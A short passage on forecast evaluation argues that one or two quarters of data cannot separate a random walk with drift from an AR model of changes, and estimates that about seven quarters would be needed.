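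One or two quarters of data are too few to rank methods whose forecasts are this similar. For the third quarter, the forecasts from the random walk with drift and the AR model of the changes differed by only 0.6 points. Even if the random walk were exactly right, ordinary quarterly variation would put the outcome closer to the AR model's forecast about 45% of the time. Distinguishing an average pace of 2.8 points a quarter from one of 4.0 would take about seven quarters of new data, if the changes vary as much as they have since the second quarter of 2024 and the pace doesn't shift again.
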